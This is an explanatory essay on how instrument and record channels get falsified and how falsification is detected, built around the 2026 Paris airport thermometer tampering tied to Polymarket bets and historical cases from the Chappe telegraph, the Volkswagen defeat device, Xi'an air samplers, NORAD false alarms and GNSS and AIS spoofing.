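# Verifying claims about the world when instruments and records may be falsified

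## The path from an event to a belief, and where it can be falsified

Most of what people know about distant, large or invisible things reaches them through instruments and records. Verification means finding out whether a claim that arrives this way is true, and it becomes a distinct problem when someone along the way has a motive to falsify the evidence. Weather services, treaty inspectors, insurers and election officials all face this problem. They usually see a number on a screen rather than the event itself. The data behind that number comes from a thermometer or a camera, then passes through wiring, a network, a database and a lot of software that they did not write.

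An observation channel is the whole path from an event, through sensor, processing, storage and display, to a person's belief. A sensor is a device that turns a physical quantity into a signal, usually an electrical one. A channel is compromised if an adversary can at least partly choose what people see at the end of it. Even an adversary who can only delay readings, or delete an occasional one, has some influence over what people believe.

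Air temperature is a convenient example because the instrument is simple and because somebody apparently falsified its readings at the largest airport in France in April 2026, when money depended on the result.

### One temperature reading, stage by stage

For a temperature reading, the path starts with the air around the thermometer. A weather station's thermometer sits in a ventilated housing that keeps off sun and rain, and the people who use its readings assume that the air inside is similar to the air for some distance around. An adversary who can reach the housing can falsify the reading without touching the electronics, by warming or cooling the housing's surroundings. The thermometer then accurately measures air that doesn't represent the area, and inspecting the software afterwards won't reveal a fault.

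In many stations, the sensor element inside the housing is a thin piece of platinum whose electrical resistance is 100 ohms at 0°C and rises by about 0.39 ohm for each degree. The station passes a small current through the platinum and measures the voltage across it. Five degrees of warming raises the resistance by a little under two ohms, and anything else that shifts the voltage by the same amount as that warming gives the same reading.

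Spoofing is feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. The best-known kind is broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals to ships and aircraft. Heating a thermometer's housing is a borderline case, because the heat is real but is not the heat the station is meant to measure. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns out the signal so that nothing usable gets through. The victim will usually notice jamming, whereas a successful spoof leaves an ordinary-looking value.

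A converter then turns the voltage into a digital number. A computer at the station applies a calibration formula, averages the result over about a minute, and attaches a time and a station identifier. Whoever controls the computer can now change the reading without physically interfering with the sensor, for example by writing 21.9 in place of 16.9. They could also edit the calibration so that every reading is half a degree too high, which is much harder to notice than a spike.

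The station then sends the number over a cable or radio link. An adversary on the link can alter, delay or drop messages, or replay old, genuine data as if they were current. Replayed data have the right noise and daily rhythm because they are real measurements, so operators in a control room can keep seeing normal values while the machinery does something else.

The weather service stores the reading in a database, and anyone who controls the database can alter old readings as well as new ones. An intruder or a dishonest employee can change yesterday's maximum, delete an hour of inconvenient readings, or relabel a reading with another date or station. The owner of the records can also withhold the ones that matter and publish the rest. Deleting or withholding records can mislead people even when every remaining number is correct.

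A program then selects some values, rounds them and puts them on a web page. Someone who controls only the page can change what readers see without touching the database. Comparing the page with the database would expose the change, but few readers do this. Finally, the reader infers from "21.9 at station 95527001" that "it reached 22°C in Paris today". That inference depends on assumptions about the housing, the clock, the label and the distance between the station and Paris, which the reader can't check from the number alone.

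A false value introduced at an early stage passes through all the later ones and gains authority because it ends up in the official database and on the official page. Securing the later stages does not prevent this. For example, if someone artificially heats the air around a thermometer, a perfectly secure network will still deliver the heated air's temperature unchanged.

### Error, falsification and misleading truth

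Instruments can also give wrong readings when nobody has tampered with them. Readings scatter slightly at random, calibrations drift over the years, and an engine idling beside a weather station can warm its housing. Unlike falsification, these ordinary errors have causes unrelated to what anyone wants. They occur whether or not they benefit anyone, do not grow when money is at stake, and do not change in response to checks.

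A good track record is better evidence against ordinary error than against deliberate falsification. If a thermometer has stayed within 0.2 degrees of the truth for ten years, and ordinary error is the only worry, an engineer can reasonably expect it to do so tomorrow. But an adversary may be waiting for the one day when a false value is useful, and ten years of accurate readings provide little evidence about that day. A single odd reading rarely shows whether the cause was error or tampering. Evidence of intent tends to come from the reading's timing, who gained from it, and marks on the equipment.

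A true reading can also leave people with a false belief. Someone might caption a real 22°C reading from last June as today's, or offer a daily maximum that lasted ten minutes as proof of a warm day. No test of whether the number has changed since the instrument produced it will detect these problems, because the fault is in the label or the selection. The heated thermometer is an awkward case because the sensor element may really have been at the temperature the station recorded, and the false claim is about the weather. It therefore helps to specify which claim is in doubt before asking whether the instrument was accurate.

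### The sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is a prediction market website where people bet on real-world events by trading contracts that pay out if the event happens. One of its daily contracts concerned the highest temperature in Paris. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* says this contract reportedly depended on a single sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport, run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's data for take-offs, landings and choosing runways.

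Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Each jump set the day's highest reading. The second jump is better documented. The temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C when the reading rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

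Reporters disagree on some details. Mealha puts the second jump on 19 April, but Insurance Journal, using the station's own data, puts it on 15 April. Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to another station on 19 April, so Mealha has probably confused the two events. Reporters also disagree on the times. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put both 7 p.m. and 9:30 p.m. on 6 April and give that day's peak as 22°C. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* gives 21°C at 7 p.m. on one date and 22°C at 9:30 p.m. on the other.

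The betting records support Travel Extra's version. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes a $735 bet on 21°C that won nearly $14,000 on 6 April. This is apparently the same win that Kennedy and colleagues describe as a bet on 22°C. Most likely, the recorded temperature jumped to 21°C at about 7 p.m. on 6 April and to 22°C at about 9:30 p.m. on 15 April, which would put the second jump after sunset.

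The account that won on 6 April was less than 30 days old, and it made another $2,200 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. On 15 April a different account staked $119 on the same kind of bet against 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply odds of about 180 to 1. Insurance Journal did not explain why traders still favoured 18°C after an afternoon peak of 18.8°C, but rounding or the timing of the readings Polymarket used may explain it. A third account turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C. The two days' contracts drew about $1.4 million in all, each with more than twice the usual volume for Paris in April.

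Long shots sometimes win, so anyone who searches a large betting site will find some lucky bettors. A stake of $119 is also rather small for someone certain of the outcome, although a bettor at such odds can stake only as much as others will bet against. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that the winning stake on 15 April was 20 times the trader's typical wager, which would make the typical wager about $6. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

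The weather data are stronger evidence than the bets. A filter that rejected only impossible temperatures would have accepted the 21.9°C reading, since data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* for the airport station, a sheet of averages and records, gives a mean April maximum of 15.8°C and an April record of 28.6°C. The signs of falsification were that the readings formed a spike and that Bubblemaps found no other station in the area that recorded it.

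Le Bourget airport, whose station now settles the bets, is about 9 km away. The station's average maximum temperatures in data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* are within half a degree of the Charles de Gaulle figures in every month. Two such stations can differ by more than that on a given evening, but a five-degree gap that opens in 12 minutes needs a local cause.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather data for insurers, noticed that humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time. The drop helps to locate the interference. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, so if the air warms from 16.9°C to 21.9°C and no moisture enters or leaves, its relative humidity falls by roughly a quarter. Real heat at the station would cause that drop by itself. Someone who altered the numbers further along the path would have had to think of changing the humidity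 as well.

Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of sensor data. The physical findings also suggest that somebody had been at the station, although the offence the agency named, tampering with an automated data processing system, sounds like computer hacking.

How they did it is unknown. The popular explanation, a battery-powered hairdryer, comes from speculation on weather and betting forums, where people also suggested a lighter. Hallali thinks a portable heat source near the housing would be enough to raise the reading by several degrees, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it. Travel Extra's headline attributes the hairdryer explanation to Météo-France, but the agency did not mention a hairdryer in its statement to DL News, and Kennedy and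 colleagues reported that the cause was unconfirmed.

In response to the complaint, the cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation on 4 May 2026 and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime (ANJ, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). On 16 July, ANJ, the French gambling regulator, ordered internet providers in France to block Polymarket. A day later, it still said only that the weather sensors "may have been hacked", and it named no suspect.

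Mealha reported that Polymarket neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the losing bets, and that it has no internal way to detect when an official source is wrong. After the change to Le Bourget, the contracts still depend on a single station, so anyone who can reach that thermometer has the same opportunity to falsify the reading.

The people who caught the falsification were comparing channels. Two channels are independent if they share no part or controller through which one adversary could falsify both, so independence depends on the adversary. The thermometer at Le Bourget is independent of the one at Charles de Gaulle if the attacker is standing beside the latter, because nothing done to one housing affects the other. But an intruder in a database that holds both stations' readings could falsify both, and agreement between them would then prove very little.

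Hallali was watching the station because insurance payouts depended on it. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, also raised the alarm, and they follow the weather out of interest. Many instruments have nobody watching them and no other instrument 9 km away for comparison. For those, as for the thermometer in Paris, we need to know how people falsify what a channel shows, how much evidence a reading provides once somebody may have falsified it, and what can check it.

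## Deceived instruments in war, trade and regulation

People have long falsified observation channels for money and military advantage. In the five deceptions below, which date from 1834 to 2016, people interfered with different stages of the channel, from the air entering a sampler to the operator passing on a message. A sixth case, the American missile warning of 9 November 1979, was an accident, but it is useful because officers saw a false attack on their screens and had only minutes to find out whether it was real.

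### False symbols in the French telegraph

From the 1790s the French government relied on the Chappe telegraph, a chain of towers 5 to 15 km apart with movable wooden arms on top. Each operator watched the neighbouring tower through a telescope and set the arms on his own tower to match, so a message could cross France in minutes. The state kept the network for its own use, according to Neatorama's *The First Cyberattack was Nearly 200 Years Ago* (2018). Traders in Bordeaux had to wait for news of the Paris bond market to arrive by road.

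The historians Holzmann and Pehrson, quoted in History of Information, write that each operator checked that the next station had copied his symbol, set an error signal if it had not, and drew every symbol in a logbook. He earned the wages of a building labourer, according to the article *Chappe telegraph*, and his superiors punished mistakes.

François Blanc and his brother, two Bordeaux businessmen, bribed telegraph operators to put errors into official messages. Parisian Fields' *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph* (2017) explains that the errors told the brothers which way the Paris market had moved that day. In the usual account, a correction sign followed each false symbol, so clerks at the end of the line removed the symbol and delivered the government's text intact. By then, an accomplice watching the towers near Bordeaux had read the false symbol. The telegraph staff took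 the errors for ordinary mistakes, and other traders assumed that nobody in town had more recent prices than they did.

Most accounts date the scheme from 1834 to 1836, but investigators listed errors by an operator called Guibout for both 1833 and 1834. The scheme may have started earlier, or the investigators may have wanted honest mistakes for comparison. Sources also disagree on the name of François's brother, whom Neatorama calls Joseph and Parisian Fields calls Louis.

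The logbooks should have contained the false symbols all along, but operators also made real mistakes, so the false symbols may not have stood out. In most retellings, the scheme was discovered because the bribed operator fell ill and told his secret to a man he hoped would take his place. The authorities searched Guibout's house and found signals. A court tried the brothers but did not punish them, because they had broken no existing law.

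### Foil fleets off the French coast

On the night before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, German commanders relied on coastal radar to detect any approaching invasion fleet. A radar transmits a pulse and times the echo. The echo from an object 20 km away returns after about 133 millionths of a second, whether or not the object is a ship. Strips of aluminium foil, which the British called Window, reflect radar strongly and fall slowly, so a large cloud of them can look like a group of ships.

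Lancaster bombers of 617 Squadron flew Operation Taxable, a feint towards Cap d'Antifer, while Stirlings of 218 Squadron flew Operation Glimmer further up the coast. The crews flew repeated loops, each slightly closer to France than the last, so that the cloud of foil they dropped advanced at about the speed of a convoy. The RAF Benevolent Fund's *Decoys and deception* puts the number of Lancasters at 16 and quotes John Bell, a bomb aimer, on practising "a strange form of navigation and flying". The charity also says the foil blocked German radar, but that would be jamming, whereas Taxable was a spoof that could only work if the radar operators saw the foil's echoes.

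Sources disagree about whether the German commanders believed the foil fleets were real. Other British aircraft were jamming the radars that faced the real fleet, and earlier attacks had put some stations out of action. According to Weapons and Warfare, the jamming was too weak to hide the real fleet from the powerful radars that had survived, and their operators detected and reported the fleet. If so, the foil could at best have made the Germans unsure which fleet mattered. British accounts describe what the aircrews did much better than what the Germans concluded.

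The deception lasted a few hours, which was all the Allies needed. It ended at dawn, because no ships had appeared behind the foil and a very large fleet had arrived in Normandy.

### Truck noises on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Igloo White was an American system for finding North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. It went into operation in late 1967, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail to pick up sound and ground vibration, and an orbiting plane relayed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center. Analysts inferred from the signals where the trucks were, and aircraft bombed those places. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had put the cost of the whole barrier, including a ground section in Vietnam, at about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo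 White*.

An enemy who knew about the sensors could make the analysts believe in trucks that weren't there, which would waste bombs and might teach the analysts to ignore real convoys. Many popular histories say this happened, but the evidence is weak. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, repeats stories that North Vietnamese troops moved the sensors or used trucks to mislead the people listening. In other stories, soldiers played recordings of engines, or hung buckets of urine in trees to set off chemical detectors designed to pick up human odor. The stories lack dates, places and unit names.

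They are plausible, because the North Vietnamese practised deception on a large scale. In an article that the CIA later released, Edward F. Puchalla wrote that communist forces across the region relied heavily on deception to conceal their activity from aerial surveillance. But hiding a truck from a camera is different from making a microphone pick up a truck that isn't there.

The Americans had a way to catch some of these tricks. In one field test they placed detectors that responded to engine ignition alongside existing seismic and acoustic sensors. About 80 percent of the activations matched. The testers attributed another 12 percent to diesel trucks, which have no spark ignition, and the remaining 8 percent to weather and lightning. A tape recorder playing engine noise would have set off the acoustic sensors but not the ignition detectors, though an empty truck driving back and forth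 would have set off both.

Nobody seems to have established how long the tricks went on, how often they worked, or whether the analysts noticed at the time.

### Diesel software that detected emissions tests

American regulators relied on a laboratory test to decide whether a diesel car was clean enough to sell. A driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. For the cars in question, the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and aggravate asthma, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

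Regulators alleged in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. The company later disclosed a second calibration, a set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The laboratory instruments worked properly. As with the heated thermometer in Paris, their readings were accurate, but people drew a false conclusion from them about conditions elsewhere.

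Regulators and buyers believed the cars met the standard on the road. The allegations covered roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States from 2008 onwards. The deception therefore lasted about six years before anyone published contrary measurements, and the company took another year to admit it.

Engineers at West Virginia University took the measurements. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired them after reports that European diesels were passing their tests but polluting heavily on the road. The engineers fitted three cars with portable exhaust analysers and drove them on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides from the engineers' research centre,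 CAFEE (2019).

On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. On the rollers at California's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both well under the limit. By those figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for engine faults beforehand and found none. Cold engines could not explain the difference either, because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines. The BMW exceeded the limit about tenfold on a hilly route, but it stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which made it harder to blame the portable analyser.

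A less thorough road test might have missed the problem. The Passat averaged six times the emissions limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches in cruise control at about 120 km/h. The engineers warned against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

The regulators' routine checks had found nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and testing thousands more with the standard laboratory procedure would have missed the problem too. CAFEE had proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the university's study but received about $69,000, and it said in its slides that serendipity played "a major role". California's regulators then pursued the discrepancy, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software. On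 18 September the EPA issued its formal notice of violation and put the cars' emissions at up to 40 times the standard (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

### Cotton in the air samplers of Xi'an

China's environment ministry relied on more than 1,300 automatic stations to measure air pollution. Each station draws in air, measures the fine particles in it, and sends the results to a national centre in Beijing every hour. The ministry used the figures to rank 74 cities, and local officials wanted low readings to improve their performance appraisals. The ministry acknowledged this conflict of interest in its June 2016 guidelines, writing that local governments "act as both player and referee", as quoted by the Reuters reporter Christian Shepherd.

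Li Sen ran air monitoring in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an. When the district's station moved to a university roof on 4 February 2016, he obtained a key and memorised the password to its monitors, according to a court summary at InforMEA, an environmental law portal. He and his staff stuffed cotton into the samplers, which disrupted the airflow and lowered the readings. According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), Li told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered his staff "to do whatever it takes" to bring the numbers down. The centre published the false readings live, and the ministry used them in rankings that went to China's cabinet.

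Caixin counts 28 acts of tampering in February and early March 2016. The court summary dates the break-ins from March to June, probably by mistake, since it also lists distorted readings from 18 February and says an audit on 5 March uncovered the fraud.

The auditors in Beijing had noticed unusually low values. Between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's reading for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour while readings at the others barely changed, presumably because someone had taken the cotton out. Two of Li's subordinates deleted surveillance footage on 7 and 9 March, but the hourly readings were already in Beijing, where they could not delete them.

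Officials in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, were using the same method. On 22 February, one of them carried two sampling devices out of sight of the security cameras and put cotton balls in them. Two days later, the site recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, the finer particles, per cubic metre, while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much.

Li had put no cotton in the neighbouring stations, so in that sense they were independent of him. But officials in two districts of the city, Chang'an and Yanliang, cheated in the same month because they were under the same kind of pressure. An auditor who compared only those two districts' stations might have found that they agreed. A resident's own air monitor would have been a better check, because residents were not under that pressure.

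Seven people went to prison for 15 to 22 months. The court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of a computer system, so blocking it with cotton was a computer crime. The French weather service's complaint treated the suspected interference with its thermometer in much the same way.

### The missile warning of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) relied on satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and ground radars that tracked the missiles to warn of a nuclear attack. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this combination an important cross-check. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. These posts also received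 some of the satellite and radar data directly.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack by about 1,400 Soviet missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that account was a distortion, because software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure.

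The staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, which William Odom forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed that the sensor data they received directly did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working and had detected no matching launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200. Knowing that the sensors worked mattered, because a broken radar would also have detected nothing in a real attack.

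Brown wrote that the officers reached a firm conclusion less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data, so the two figures may start from different moments. Accounts of the response differ more. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he also had a reason to be reassuring.

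Accounts also differ on when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a 3 a.m. call reporting 2,200 missiles. Robert Gates, later CIA director, placed it in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, when a faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages and screens showed totals such as 200 and 2,020.

The response in June took longer to settle. Bomber crews started their engines about two minutes after the false warning appeared, and the Strategic Air Command took 33 minutes to end its alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that the operators gave far too much weight to random numbers on a display when the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. NORAD's staff could not see what their own system was sending to the other posts. Engineers later added a display that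 showed them, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

### How the deceptions came to light

| Case | Stage attacked | Duration | Means of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| French telegraph | Relay of symbols between towers | About two years | The operator told someone, by the usual account |
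| Taxable and Glimmer | Signal reaching the radar | A few hours | Daylight and the real landings |
| Igloo White | Surroundings of the sensors | Unknown | No documented exposure |
| Volkswagen | Engine settings during the test | About six years until publication | Portable analysers on the road, then an admission |
| Xi'an | Air entering the sampler | About a month | Comparison with nearby stations |
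| NORAD (accident) | Processing and display | Six to eight minutes | Direct data from satellites and radars |

These cases show that independent channels expose some deceptions, but not that they expose most. Independent measurements exposed two of the five deliberate deceptions, or three of six if we add the Paris thermometer. An informer probably exposed the Blancs, and the foil fleets had served their purpose by the time dawn revealed them. The cross-check in the NORAD alarm succeeded, but nobody was trying to defeat it. An adversary faking an attack might also have tried to falsify or block the direct sensor data.

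A second channel also helps only if someone compares it with the first and investigates any difference. The auditors in Beijing already had readings from the neighbouring stations, and it was their job to check them. In the Volkswagen case, there was no second channel until a small research group paid for one.

A more serious problem is that any such count omits undiscovered deceptions. Suppose there are 100 deceptions, and an independent channel exists for only 20. Comparison exposes 15 of those 20, and informers expose 5 of the other 85. A historian would find 20 known cases and calculate that independent channels had exposed 75 percent of them, while 80 deceptions remained unknown. We therefore can't estimate from known cases how often falsification succeeds. The same limit applies to Stuxnet, the malware that hid sabotage at an Iranian nuclear plant behind normal-looking readings, and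 to the false satellite signals that placed ships at airports, which we know about because somebody noticed them.

There is some evidence of cases missing from the record. ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before on-road testing became part of the approval process there. It found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages, which it took to indicate that manufacturers were probably using prohibited software. ICCT set the thresholds for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading does not prove intent, but the result suggests that Volkswagen was unusual mainly in getting caught. Accidental errors can also go unrecorded. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

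Wartime cases have the opposite bias, because once a war is over, the side that carried out a deception has good reason to talk about it and little reason to play down its effect. That may be why the stories about foil fleets and buckets of urine are much better known than any evidence that these deceptions worked.

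## False signals fed to sensors

An adversary who falsifies the signal before it reaches the sensor leaves the equipment intact. The foil off the French coast worked this way, and so, apparently, did the heat at Charles de Gaulle airport. By far the most common attack of this kind today imitates signals from the satellites that ships and aircraft use to navigate. A rarer kind, the transduction attack, makes a sensor report a false value by exploiting its physics, such as an unintended response to sound or radio waves.

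### How a receiver calculates its position

The American GPS is the best known of the global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Europe, Russia and China run the others. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive.

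For satellite number i, the range equation, leaving out small corrections for the atmosphere, is

ρᵢ = c(t − tᵢ) = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured range, c is the speed of light, tᵢ is the time of sending and t is the time of arrival on the receiver's clock. The satellite is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) and the receiver is at (x, y, z). The last term accounts for the receiver's cheap clock, which is fast by an unknown amount b. There are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

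Light travels 299.8 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in a satellite signal's arrival time changes the calculated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. If all the signals arrive a microsecond late, the calculated position stays the same, because the whole delay is counted as receiver clock error, b. To change the position shown on a ship's chart, a spoofer has to change the arrival times relative to one another.

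Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. The spoofer chooses the delays between the imitated signals, and the trip from the antenna to a ship delays all the signals equally. By the range equation, every receiver that locks onto these signals calculates the same false position, however far apart the ships are, so a hundred ships can appear to be at one airport.

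### Why the old civilian signal is easy to imitate

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them, which is all that jamming requires. A spoofer must also give the false signal the right structure, but the structure of the original civilian signal, L1 C/A, is public because manufacturers need it to build receivers. The signal also has no authentication, so a forger can reproduce everything in it. A receiver will usually lock onto a stronger signal if it has the right format.

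Many ships use only this signal, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). In the same piece, Humphreys, who works at the lab, says that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any other. Scientific American, however, reports that some newer ships and aircraft are getting better antennas and receivers. Galileo, the European system, has let users authenticate its data since 2025, according to Hunt's *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*.

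A gradual drift in a ship's reported position is much harder to spot than a sudden jump. If the position jumps 30 km inland in a second, everyone on the bridge knows that something is wrong. But if a ship is sailing at 10 knots and a spoofer moves its false position sideways by half a metre per second, the navigator sees what looks like an ordinary current of about one knot. To create this drift, the spoofer needs to change the signals' relative arrival times by only a few billionths of a second each second, and a filter that rejects impossible speeds will accept the result. If the crew steers to cancel the imaginary current, the ship will be 1.8 km off course after an hour.

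In 2008 Humphreys built the first publicly acknowledged civilian GPS spoofer. In June 2013 he tested a gradual spoof on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. With permission, his students broadcast false signals that slowly took over from the real ones without setting off an alarm. They then shifted the false position slightly to one side. The yacht appeared to have left its planned route, so the crew steered to correct it, which took the yacht off its real course. After several corrections it was hundreds of metres to one side of the planned route, while the chart on the bridge showed it on course. The students were on board, close to the yacht's antennas, which made the test easier than an attack from another ship or the shore.

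Most of the spoofing that people now notice is cruder than this, but Lloyd's List Intelligence's *GNSS Interference* lists gradual drift among the signs of interference at sea, along with clusters of ships and impossible locations. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, says Iran has been accused many times over the years of steering particular ships into its waters this way to seize them. A successful drift would leave few traces, so other cases may have gone unnoticed.

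### How one ship's false position reaches everyone else

Large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed so that others can avoid it. The position comes from the ship's satellite receiver. If that receiver locks onto a false signal, the beacon sends the false position to every ship and coastal station in range, and tracking websites then publish it.

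Humphreys thinks seeing other ships in the wrong places is a greater danger to a crew than losing its own position. An experienced crew that sees itself circling on dry land will stop trusting the screen and use landmarks and radar. But the other ships will still be misplaced on its chart, even if its own receiver works perfectly. In normal times, 130 to 150 vessels a day pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down. Analysts quoted by Hunt said interference may have contributed to a collision between the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle* off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025.

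Some of the backups also rely on GPS, which sets clocks on board and feeds some radar equipment, so a false signal can degrade an instrument that the crew thinks of as separate. Faragher also points out that the beacon a sailor wears in case of falling overboard gets its position from satellites, so a false signal would probably send rescuers to the wrong place.

People on shore can also draw false conclusions. Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* describes ships that appeared to be in Iranian ports, so banks and insurers could think they were breaking sanctions. On 10 March 2026, ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. According to Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026), the ship-tracking website MarineTraffic found that these tracks did not match the ships' reported headings. A large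 ship's heading normally comes from a compass, so it can stay correct when the position is false.

AIS positions can also be false without any interference with satellite signals. The tanker *Xi Wang Mu*, which was under US sanctions, falsified its location and appeared to be at a Hindu temple in India, according to an analysis reported by Marine Link. In November 2026, somebody used false AIS signals to invent a ship. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that an Iranian tanker with no track record signalled on 23 November that it had sailed past the US naval blockade. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) names it as *Khat Shekan* and says it first appeared around 21 November. Within hours, the tracking firm TankerTrackers said that it did not exist, and satellite images showed no ship making the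 reported movements.

A ship's disappearance from tracking data is just as ambiguous, because jamming may have blocked its position reports or the crew may have turned off its AIS beacon. Crews near Hormuz have good reason to turn it off, since Iranian forces were particularly likely to attack or harass ships with AIS on, according to a November advisory from JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping.

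### Counting ships in the Gulf

Spoofing distorts a ship's track, while jamming often leaves no valid positions (*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, 2026). The firms and newspapers that publish counts of such interference often call both jamming.

The method of counting also determines which attacks get counted. UKMTO (2025), a British office that takes reports from merchant ships, looked for commercial vessels of more than 1,000 gross tons that appeared to exceed 25 knots. It warned that such speeds could come from spoofing, other interference or misreporting. This method finds ships whose reported positions jump, but it would miss gradual drift and ships that stop reporting their positions because of jamming.

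On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf experienced interference within 24 hours, by Windward's count. About 10,000 vessels operate in the area at any time, so roughly one in nine was affected. Windward called the interference jamming, but its maps placed ships at an airport and a nuclear power plant and showed hundreds more moving in circles, which are signs of spoofing. The total therefore includes both, and spoofing probably accounts for a large share.

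Windward had counted a higher peak of 1,155 affected ships in a day between 15 and 18 June 2025, during the earlier fighting between Israel and Iran, when the average was 972 a day. Those figures were also labelled jamming, although some of the ships appeared to be on land in Iran.

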